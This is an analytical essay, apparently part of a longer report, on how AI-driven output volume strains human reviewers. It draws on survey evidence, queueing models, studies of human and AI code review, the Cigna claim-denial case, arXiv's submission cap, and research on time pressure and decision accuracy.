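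The survey also asked AI users whether they had ever had "brain fry", and 14% said yes. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the survey defined this as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Respondents had to judge for themselves what caused their fatigue, and the question did not distinguish people who had felt it once from people who feel it every day. The share ranged from 26% in marketing to 6% in legal departments. Lawyers routinely check documents, so checking is probably not the only cause of brain fry.

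People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than those without it. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* points out that all the data are self-reports and that BCG advises companies on adopting AI. The survey also can't establish what causes what, because people with too much work may use more AI tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes.

*More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a finance director in the survey who, after a long session of drafting and summarising with AI, could no longer judge whether the output made sense and stopped until the next day. An official with 70 claims to clear by five o'clock might notice the same problem but couldn't put off checking the output.

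Software engineers in *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) also found it tiring to evaluate several plausible solutions and discard most of them. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described mental strain from the volume of AI output and from checking it repeatedly. Both papers help explain what is tiring about the work, but we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

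AI can also make work less tiring. In the BCG survey, people who used it to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. This is some evidence against the worry among psychologists, reported in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), that people need mindless tasks to recover. But burnout is emotional exhaustion, while brain fry is supposed to be cognitive, so an official who no longer has to type addresses may like her job more and still find all the remaining work hard.

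### How a faster pace could erode deliberation

Together, these findings suggest one way AI could make people worse at oversight, though the evidence for it is uneven. Employers come to expect the speed that AI allows. To keep up, people switch between more tasks, and interruptions break up their reasoning. Managers may not notice the damage, because speed is easier to measure than care.

There is decent evidence that employers expect more of workers once AI is available. Lazer and colleagues found that 66% of workers say this has happened to them in workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, compared with 25% where only a few people do. AI may not explain the whole gap, since demanding employers may also be the ones who push AI hardest. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* describes a poll commissioned by Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software,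 in which 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using it. The Korean survey suggests that expectations don't rise everywhere, especially where quotas stay fixed.

Experiments support the idea that switching between tasks can hurt performance. In *Why Is It So Hard to Do My Work?* (2009), the organisational psychologist Sophie Leroy introduced the term "attention residue" for thoughts about one task that persist after a person moves to another. In her experiments, people who had to leave a task unfinished found it hard to stop thinking about it and did worse on the next one. Even people who finished the first task didn't always stop thinking about it, but they did so more easily if they had completed it under time pressure, so a deadline can sometimes help.

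Working with several AI agents means leaving tasks unfinished all day. Jack Downey, who builds automated workflows with AI, says in CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* that one task might take five seconds, another fifty and another five minutes, and that he usually has several windows open. He probably carries some attention residue from one window to the next, but this is an inference from Leroy's experiments, which didn't involve AI.

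Even very short interruptions can do harm. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick interrupted people who were carrying out steps in a fixed order. Interruptions of about three seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and slightly longer ones tripled it. An official comparing a bank statement with an employer's letter also has to keep her place, and a message at the wrong moment might make her skip the last page.

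By contrast, in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that people answering emails finished sooner when interrupted, with no loss of quality, though they felt more stress and time pressure. Checking a claim seems closer to the task with fixed steps than to answering email, but neither experiment involved overseeing an AI system.

The claim about managers rests mostly on inference. Help Net Security reports that some organisations reward employees for how much AI output they produce or how many tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies bill for, they use. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, uses economic theory to show that if an employer can measure only part of a job and pays for that part, employees will shift their effort towards it. Jiang and colleagues report that when offices went remote in 2020, hours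 rose more in jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring tools, but they did not measure how carefully people worked.

In the benefits office, the manager can see by five o'clock how many letters the official has sent. If one of the letters wrongly refuses a claimant because of €750 in back pay, the manager may find out months later, and only if the claimant appeals.

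## What happens to review when AI produces more than people can read?

Suppose six people review code for a software team, and its programmers submit 30 changes a day. If a proper review takes an hour, the team needs 30 hours of review a day, or five hours from each reviewer. If the programmers then start using AI and submit 60 changes a day, each reviewer needs ten hours a day for reviews alone.

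The time available for each change is

reviewer hours ÷ number of changes,

so if the six still have 30 hours between them, each of the 60 changes gets half an hour. This is Naito's inequality rearranged: C ÷ V has to be at least L, or some changes won't get a proper review.

L may grow too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. If AI wrote all 60 changes and each round took as long as before, the team would need about 67 hours a day.

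### Why queues grow before the hours run out

Unreviewed changes start to pile up well before a team's workload fills its hours. Changes arrive in clumps and some take much longer to review than others, so a reviewer who has enough time on average still falls behind on some days. She can catch up only in working time that new changes don't fill, and she has less of that time as her workload grows.

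The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer, changes that arrive at random, and reviews that vary widely in length. Let u be the share of her time that she is busy, and let W be the average wait before she starts on a change, counted in average-length reviews. A new change has to wait for every change ahead of it, and each of those takes one review on average, so W equals the average number of changes that are waiting or under review. That number also equals the rate at which changes arrive, which is u per review-length of time, multiplied by how long each one stays, which is its wait plus its own review. Therefore

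W = u × (W + 1), which gives W = u ÷ (1 − u).

If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is as long as 4 reviews take. At 90% it is 9 reviews, and at 95% it is 19. If she has time for 100 one-hour reviews a month and receives 95 instead of 80, her work grows by 19%, but the average wait grows almost fivefold, from 4 to 19 hours of her reviewing time. At 100 or more reviews a month, the formula no longer applies because the queue never stops growing.

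Real waits can be shorter than this. If every review took exactly the same time, the wait would be half as long. Waits are also much shorter when six reviewers share one queue than when each has their own, because a change goes to whoever is free first. With the model's other assumptions unchanged, the wait with a shared queue is about 0.4 times the average review time when reviewers are busy 80% of the time and 2.9 times at 95%, which is still about a sevenfold rise. These figures assume that each reviewer can review any change, which is optimistic for a large program.

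If six reviewers each have at most six hours a day for review, and each change takes an hour, they can review 36 changes a day. They can keep up with 30 changes a day, which would fill 83% of their review time. With 60 a day, the backlog grows by 24 changes daily and reaches 480 after 20 working days. The team can let changes wait, hire more reviewers, skim, or limit how many changes come in.

### Waiting and hiring

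Much of the evidence on this comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. People propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which others can review before the project accepts, or "merges", the change. AI agents now open pull requests too, and AIDev is a public dataset of them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the AIDev dataset to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over about seven months in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This doesn't show that people read more slowly, because the figure includes the time before a reviewer first looked at the change. The backlog may have grown, reviewers may have put off routine AI changes, or agents may have started submitting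 at different times of day.

To review 60 changes a day at the old pace, the team would need twelve reviewers instead of six. New reviewers also have to learn the program before they can spot problems in a change, and until then they will probably take up the experienced reviewers' time with questions. Having an AI system do the reviewing is much cheaper.

### Having AI review the code

AI review of AI code is already common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counts 47,259 cases in which one AI product reviewed a change written by another. The most common pairing was Copilot reviewing Codex's changes, with 18,114 cases.

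*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this question. The researchers analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods. The first had no generative AI reviewers, the second began when a language model first commented on changes, and the third began with the first agent that could look things up and run tools before commenting. They compared how long reviews took in each period, measured in days from opening to decision per thousand lines changed.

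Reviews became faster in most projects once agents arrived. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines. In those that made little use of the earlier language models and then adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. The remaining 22% of projects had used language models for almost all their reviews from early on, and their review speed didn't change significantly.

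Some of this gain may come from how it was measured. Reviews that involved agents tended to cover larger changes, and a larger change lowers the number of days per thousand lines even if the decision takes just as long. But in the projects that got faster, reviews that an agent started were also less likely to take more than two days, so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality. They measured quality by looking for "review smells", warning signs in the process such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description. In the periods with AI reviewers, 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed had at least one smell, compared with 78% to 94% of those where AI took part.

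Most of the difference comes from a single smell, which is present when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes. A project that has one AI tool comment on everything will show this smell automatically, so the result is less bad than it sounds. It could still be a real weakness, because a tool that misses one kind of problem will miss it every time. But the study didn't count bugs, so it doesn't show whether the code got better or worse.

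In the study's reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the change looked very reasonable, and the project merged it. The reviewer may have read every line, but if not, the human review depended on one AI system's summary of another's work. A team that relies on such summaries saves time but gives up some of the human oversight that the time was meant for.

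### Do people still read the code?

Published figures on how often people review agents' code differ widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset and found that 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI, and only 16% showed any sign of a person taking part. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts from the same dataset but keeps only closed pull requests in more popular projects. Of those 11,048 pull requests, 1,249 (11%) had no human comment.

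Neither number is a good measure of oversight. Someone who types "thanks" counts as present, while a person who reads a change carefully and approves it without comment does not. The results also depend heavily on which projects are chosen. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, a person visibly took part in 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. Much of the code people write also gets no recorded human review.

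About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's pull requests. A reviewer might give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced the full histories of projects in another collection of agents' work. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes that people wrote. The frequent claim that nobody reads AI code therefore describes 2025 better than 2026, at least in public projects.

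Agarwal and colleagues warn that reasonable changes in method can reverse their results. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. If he counts as an independent reviewer, agents' code gets more independent review than people's code, and if he counts as the author, it gets less. He surely provides some oversight of the AI, since he checks its output and can reject it, but the project has lost the check by a second person that code review used to provide.

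Even if people review the code, they may be skimming. The reviewers that Yu and colleagues followed approved 30% of agents' pull requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 37% in the later half. As they gained experience, their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects went down. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people got used to approving AI code as their workload grew and inspected it less.

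That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less. Nobody measured the quality of the code. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved only 42%, which is far from automatic approval. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approvals rose with experience, but it didn't find the predicted shift to lower-effort comments.

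A better test would check whether reviewers miss a known fault. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *More Code, Less Reuse*. They looked for new code that repeats what a program can already do, which causes trouble later because somebody may fix a bug in one copy and forget the other. For each pull request, they found the new function that most resembled an existing one and scored the resemblance. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Yet reviewers expressed less anger or disgust when commenting on agents' code than on people's code, and were more often neutral or joyful. Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant.

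This conclusion goes further than the data. The scores come from 617 pull requests in one project, while the comments come from 3,858 across many projects, and a reviewer can ask for a duplicate to be removed without getting angry. Still, duplication is the kind of fault a hurried reviewer would miss. The new function may be correct, and the older one that makes it unnecessary is elsewhere in the program. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to know or search the rest of the code, much as the benefits official has to reach the employer's letter on the last page of the file.

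### Signing without reading

The clearest documented case of skimming involves a much simpler system than today's AI agents, and predates them. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

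At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials took 100 hours. At 12.6 minutes each, the time a claim took in the benefits office, they would have taken 63,000 hours. A reviewer who works 40 days of seven and a half hours in two months has 300 hours, so Cigna would have needed about 210 reviewers. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors and wouldn't be efficient. He also argued that the system only identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when healthcare costs less.

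Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had been treated before their claims were reviewed, so no one went without care, although some patients were billed for their treatment.

One of these patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose claim for a $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused as medically unnecessary. The test had shown a deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case and still got it wrong, so more time alone wouldn't have helped here.

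Most errors of this kind would never be discovered. According to a company document, Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The company did track speed, and it sent each doctor a monthly scorecard with the number of cases cleared.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if doctors did rubber-stamp the software's output, they would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. ProPublica also reported that a US House committee asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. The committee's chair noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, were overturned. Those denials were refusals to authorise treatment in advance, so the figure is weak evidence about PXDX. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members also sued in federal court in California, alleging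 that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. These inquiries and allegations don't establish that Cigna broke the law.

Cigna could have spent those 100 hours differently. At 12.6 minutes each, they would have been enough to review about 476 claims properly. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen pieces of work an auditor has to examine to find at least one failure. If a share p of the work is faulty and the auditor examines n pieces, the chance is

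1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of cases are faulty, auditing 45 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty case, and auditing 90 gives a 99% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. A sample of 476 would therefore have been very likely to reveal a rule that wrongly denied even one claim in 50. But finding the fault helps people outside the sample only if the company then corrects the rule and reopens their claims. Auditing a sample also doesn't satisfy a law that requires a doctor to review each claim.

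### Limiting what comes in

If reviewers can't keep up, an organisation can limit how much it accepts. Volunteer moderators at arXiv, a research site where scientists post papers before peer review, check whether submissions meet its standards. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and those from September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026) announced the cap as a "stopgap" in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

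Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anybody could produce papers. That limit helped keep moderators from receiving more papers than they could review, and AI removed it without anyone deciding that it should go.

Before the cap, arXiv had stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and announced year-long bans for people who submit AI slop (Gault, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said a relatively small share of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time with low-quality papers. Other people's papers could be delayed "for days or weeks as a result".

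The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the cap because moderators have to spend time on them too. This is sensible, since a bad paper can take as long to check as a good one. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, expects large collaborations to get round it by having their members take turns submitting.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, despite the cap. This is too little evidence to call the cap a failure. October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose only about 1%, and we don't know how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The cap also limits how much each person submits, not how many people submit, so it could reduce the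 moderators' work on papers from the most prolific authors even while the total grows. Judging whether it works would require data on how long moderators take and what they let through.

Software projects more often set conditions than quotas. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. These reviewers wanted a limited change with an explanation, evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They didn't reject changes just because AI wrote them.

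Such conditions lower V by discouraging some people from submitting, and lower L by making contributors do work that reviewers would otherwise do. The most useful condition is probably that a person must answer questions, because an AI system can also write a convincing explanation.

But strict conditions also keep out people a project might want. Rahman and colleagues describe research on 294 projects in which the share of one-time contributors' changes that got merged was 18% lower than the researchers would have expected without AI-generated contributions. Some of the unmerged changes were presumably slop, but others must have come from beginners who would have become useful reviewers in a few years.

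A team can limit the number of AI-generated changes more easily when it both produces and reviews them. *Pomona* (2026) describes an AI agent at the financial data company Bloomberg that makes small improvements to existing code. To control how many changes it received, the team had one of its members start the agent by hand each time. Of the 39 resulting pull requests, 26 fixed violations of coding rules, and most needed only a brief review. When a task was becoming too large to review easily, the agent put part of it on a list for later. The trial was small and the tasks were easy, but the team never had to review more than it had asked for.

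The benefits office can't do the same with its claims, because people apply when they can't pay the rent.

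## Does more time improve human judgement?

People make worse judgements when their time is cut, but giving them more time than they would choose to take helps much less unless they also have something useful to do with it. The evidence comes from people who decide without AI advice, such as doctors diagnosing written cases, examiners reviewing patent applications and volunteers solving puzzles. It is relevant to oversight because the benefits official needs her own view before she can catch a plausible error in a draft.

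### A model of quick decisions

People who decide faster on a given task tend to make more errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Monkeys, rodents and insects show it too, according to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence until she has enough to decide.

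*The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) applies its model to a task in which people watch dots on a screen. Some dots move together, left or right, while the rest move at random, and the viewer has to say which way the group is going. In the model, each moment of watching adds a little evidence to a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the correct answer raises the total, and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. Because the evidence is noisy, the total tends to rise but fluctuates along the way. The viewer answers as soon as the total reaches a boundary, correctly if it is the one above zero and wrongly if it is the one below.

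Let a be the distance from zero to either boundary, which is the amount of evidence she demands before answering. Let v be the drift, the average amount by which the total rises in one unit of time. It is higher when the dots are easier to read or the viewer is better at reading them. Let s be the noise, the standard deviation of the random part of the evidence over one unit of time. Then

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2av/s²))

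mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²),

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The decision time leaves out the moments she needs to take in the picture and press a key. Both formulas appear, with other letters, in Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, and in Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*.

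The second formula follows from the first. If E is the error rate, the total ends at +a in a share 1 − E of her decisions and at −a in the rest, so its average final value is a × (1 − 2E). The total rises by v per unit of time on average, so its average final value is also v times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal gives a mean time of (a/v) × (1 − 2E), and 1 − 2E equals tanh(av/s²).

Suppose v and s are both 1. With a boundary of 0.5, the viewer gets 27% of her answers wrong and takes 0.23 units of time on average. With a boundary of 1, she gets 12% wrong and takes 0.76 units, and with a boundary of 2, she gets 2% wrong and takes 1.93.

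Each extra bit of time therefore prevents fewer errors than the last. A viewer with a boundary of 1 makes 15 more errors per 100 decisions if she loses 0.53 units of time, but only about 7 fewer if she gains the same amount.

More time doesn't help if the evidence is uninformative. When v is zero, she is wrong half the time wherever she sets the boundary, and a higher boundary only makes her slower. More time can hurt if the evidence is misleading. If an official has seen the bank statement but not the employer's letter, her evidence points towards refusal, which amounts to a negative v. If v is −1, the error rate is 88% with a boundary of 1 and 98% with a boundary of 2. Thinking longer about what she has read makes her surer of the wrong answer, so she has to read the letter to do better.

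### What a quota rewards

Suppose each decision takes another half unit of time for everything besides thinking, such as opening the file and sending the letter. With v and s still at 1, a person gets the following done in 100 units of time:

| Boundary | Decisions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 137 | 100 | 37 |
| 1 | 79 | 70 | 9 |
| 2 | 41 | 40 | 0.7 |

If a manager sets a quota of 130 decisions, this person has to use a boundary close to 0.5. Paying her only for correct decisions wouldn't change that, because the lowest boundary in the table also produces the most correct decisions.

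The incentive reverses if the people who make errors bear the consequences. Bogacz and colleagues define the reward rate as the share of correct decisions divided by the average time each decision takes, including any delay that follows an error. If the decision-maker had to spend ten units of time putting each error right, the boundary of 0.5 would yield 21 correct decisions per 100 units and the boundary of 2 would yield 38. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal causes the claimant weeks of worry but doesn't affect the official, at least until somebody appeals.

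In two experiments, Bogacz and colleagues rewarded participants for correct answers and let them choose their own pace. On average, participants answered more slowly and accurately than would have earned them the most, perhaps because they cared about being right for its own sake or allowed for their poor sense of time. But the 30% to 50% who earned the most gathered about as much evidence before answering as the theory predicts. An employer who promotes people by output may select for people who work this way.

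The formulas can't predict the official's own error rate. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage choices between two options, with average response times under about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they exclude reasoning tasks. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling response times for two choice decisions*, suggest that much longer decisions probably involve several attempts. Even for quick choices, the model can't explain some effects of hurrying if hurrying changes only the boundary. For work that takes minutes, the model is best used as a source of predictions to test. The most useful prediction is that losing time should hurt more than gaining the same amount helps.

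### Telling people to hurry or to reflect

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) reports an experiment that can test this prediction on reasoning. It compared people who were hurried, people told to reflect and people left alone. Most earlier experiments had compared hurried people with only one of the other two groups, so they couldn't separate the harm of haste from the benefit of reflection.

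The 1,706 participants, recruited online in the United States, answered twelve puzzles about probability and statistics. In one, they read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They then ranked several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people rank the second above the first, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers told one group to give the first answer that came to mind, told another to reflect deeply before answering, and let a control group take as long as it liked.

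The control group typically spent 33 seconds on each puzzle and got 58.9% of them right. The hurried group typically spent 25 seconds and got 52.2% right, and the reflective group typically spent 41 seconds and got 61.6% right. Losing eight seconds thus lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while gaining eight raised it by only 2.7. The model predicts this lopsided pattern, though puzzles like these are well outside its range.

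Even the 2.7-point gain is doubtful. It reached statistical significance in only one of the five main analyses, and only just. It was no longer significant once Lawson and colleagues controlled for how well people knew the relevant rules, because the reflective group happened to know slightly more of them. The figures De Neys cites in defence of intuition, 62% and 52%, compare the reflective group with the hurried one, and most of that gap arose because haste made the hurried group do worse.

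Knowing the right rule mattered far more than slowing down. At least a day before the puzzles, participants had answered easy questions that tested the same rules without a tempting wrong answer. In one, they judged whether Sally's car was more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, or to have Bluetooth speakers and be green. In the control group, people who answered both easy questions for a rule correctly solved 68.5% of the matching puzzles, while those who answered neither correctly solved 26.5%. Some of this gap must reflect general ability, since knowledge of the rules was not randomly assigned. Still, the result supports the view that more time does not make up for a lack of competence.

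Lawson and colleagues looked for evidence that slowing down helps people who do know the rule, since they have something to apply in the extra time, but found no sign of it. They found hints that haste harmed these people most, but that result depended on how they analysed the data.

In an experiment in Nairobi, Enke and colleagues (2020) offered people the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. People took much longer over the questions, yet success rates barely changed on five of the six tasks. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that includes the bat-and-ball problem, on which the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most adults can do the arithmetic in those questions but go wrong because they think of a tempting wrong answer first, and extra effort can correct that mistake.

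### Making people wait

People can ignore advice to reflect, but they can't skip a forced wait. Designers of AI tools have borrowed the idea of forced waits. Two experiments without AI tested such waits on questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test and got different results.

In one experiment, psychologists gave five puzzles to 3,667 adults in the UK, divided among 18 conditions with about 200 people in each. Some people couldn't submit an answer for the first 10 or 20 seconds, and a message asked them to consider their answer carefully. Neither wait made them more accurate than the control groups, who averaged 2.2 correct answers out of five. Time limits of 5 and 10 seconds did make people less accurate, even though many overran the limit.

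Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, found that waiting helped. They gave 598 people six questions, making one group wait a minute before answering each and giving another group at most 30 seconds for each. According to their regression estimates, people got about 43% of the questions right at their own pace, 49% with the wait and 36% with the limit.

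The length of the wait is one plausible reason for the difference. In the UK experiment, the median answer under the 10-second wait took 20 seconds, so the wait was probably over before most people were ready to answer. A one-minute wait, by contrast, is long enough for people to get bored with a puzzle of two or three lines and check their arithmetic.

Chance is another possible explanation. Both experiments had about 200 people in each group, too few to detect a gain of a few points reliably. When Bilancini and colleagues compared the number of correct answers per person, the gain from waiting was only marginal (p = 0.06), and so was the loss from the time limit. Their result looks firmer when every answer is counted separately, but six answers from the same person aren't independent. They also report that waiting helped men but not women, but that analysis was unplanned, and the difference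 between the sexes was small enough to be chance.

The two experiments agree that people under a time limit give more wrong answers that aren't even tempting. On the bat-and-ball question, these are answers other than ten cents or five. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that hurried people may misread the question or become confused. A hurried official might therefore misread €1,150 as €1,510, as well as jump to the obvious refusal.

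Reconsidering a rushed answer seems to undo the harm of rushing but add little beyond that. In Lawson and colleagues' study, some participants answered each puzzle immediately and then again after reflecting. They got 50.7% right at first and 59.1% the second time, almost the same as the control group's 58.9%. The same pattern appeared in the UK experiment when people answered within 5 seconds and then had at least 10 more seconds to reconsider.

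Emotional decisions may be different. Neo and colleagues (2013) had people wait 15 minutes before responding to an offer to share some money, and fewer rejected it, possibly because their anger had faded. An official who has just spoken to a rude claimant might benefit from a walk before deciding the claim, even if she learns nothing new.

### Giving people something to do

The UK experiment also tested ways to make people think that involved more than waiting, and the most effective was a short course. People answered three questions designed to trip them up, saw the correct answers with an explanation of each bias, and wrote four sentences about what they had learned. This raised their scores on the later puzzles by 0.58 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 72nd percentile. A shorter version, with the correct answers but no explanation or writing, raised scores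 by 0.31.

Having to justify each answer in a sentence or more raised scores by 0.19, a small effect. When the psychologists compared this group with each of their two control groups separately, only one difference was significant. An earlier experiment found a larger effect of 0.47, but other experiments have found that justification does nothing or makes decisions worse. A small payment for each correct answer helped about as much as having to justify it.

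The course probably seems more effective in this experiment than it would in an office, because its three questions were the same sort of puzzle as the test that followed a few minutes later. A benefits official would need training on how income rules go wrong, and she would have to remember it months later during ordinary work. The requirement to justify a decision is easier to transfer, since she already has to record her reasons. But she can write a fluent justification for a refusal without reading the rest of the file.

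These puzzles also leave out the largest part of her job, which is reading the evidence. Participants can read all the evidence they need in seconds because it fits into one short paragraph, so extra time only gives them another chance to reason about it. Someone who hasn't finished reading a file can also use the time to read new evidence, so the puzzles may well understate how much extra time would help her.

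### Radiologists and patent examiners

Radiologists need time to look at a scan before they can interpret it. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. The rate of major misses rose from 10% to 27%. This was a pilot study, and five volunteers who know they are being timed may not behave as they would on a busy shift. But the increase is large, and it is plausible because a scan consists of hundreds of images and a radiologist who hurries may skip the ones that show a small tumour.

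The best evidence from ordinary working life comes from the US patent office. An examiner there has about 19 hours on average to read an application, search for earlier inventions that might rule it out, write up any objections and answer the applicant's replies. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so with each promotion it gives them fewer hours for the same kind of application. Examiners at the top of the scale get roughly half as long as those near the bottom.

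In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time for each application. Following the same people avoids comparing careful examiners with careless ones. With less time, the examiners searched less for earlier inventions, raised fewer objections and granted more patents. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that if every examiner had as many hours per application as junior examiners get, the share of applications granted would fall by nearly a fifth.

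Promoted examiners have more experience and less supervision as well as less time for each application, and either difference could help explain why they grant more patents. Frakes and Wasserman found that the additional patents were weaker than average, which suggests that examiners weren't granting more simply because experience helped them recognise sound applications sooner. The effect of less supervision is harder to rule out, so the estimate is less secure than one from an experiment.

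Patent examiners tend to grant applications because they need a reason to refuse, and if they run out of time before finding one, the applicant gets the patent. When the benefits official reviews a drafted refusal, she instead needs a reason to overturn it, and the claimant loses if she doesn't find one.

This study also suggests that more time can help, since it implies that examiners with longer allotments reject more weak applications. An examiner can always use five extra hours to search more documents. Mark Lemley argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that extra hours would be wasted, because most patents never matter and courts can deal with the few that do. Frakes and Wasserman later calculated in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) that longer reviews would save more in lawsuits and other legal costs than they would cost in examiners' time.

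### Do slower doctors make better diagnoses?

Time pressure also makes diagnosis less accurate. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* (2016), ALQahtani and colleagues had senior medical residents in Saudi Arabia diagnose written cases. After each case, half of the residents saw a message that they were behind schedule. Those residents had an average accuracy of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the others, so they made 37% more errors.

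Doctors are often advised to slow down. *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), by Geoffrey Norman, Jonathan Sherbino, Sandra Monteiro and their colleagues, tested this advice on 204 Canadian medical residents, who each diagnosed 20 written cases on a computer. The researchers told 96 of them to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 89 seconds per case and got 45.0% of the diagnoses right, while the quick group took 69 seconds and got 44.5% right.

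The comparison tested whether telling competent people to be more careful makes them more accurate, and 20 extra seconds per case brought almost no improvement in accuracy. The two groups took part in different years, so the comparison wasn't randomised. It also didn't test severe time pressure, because the quick group could take as long as it needed.

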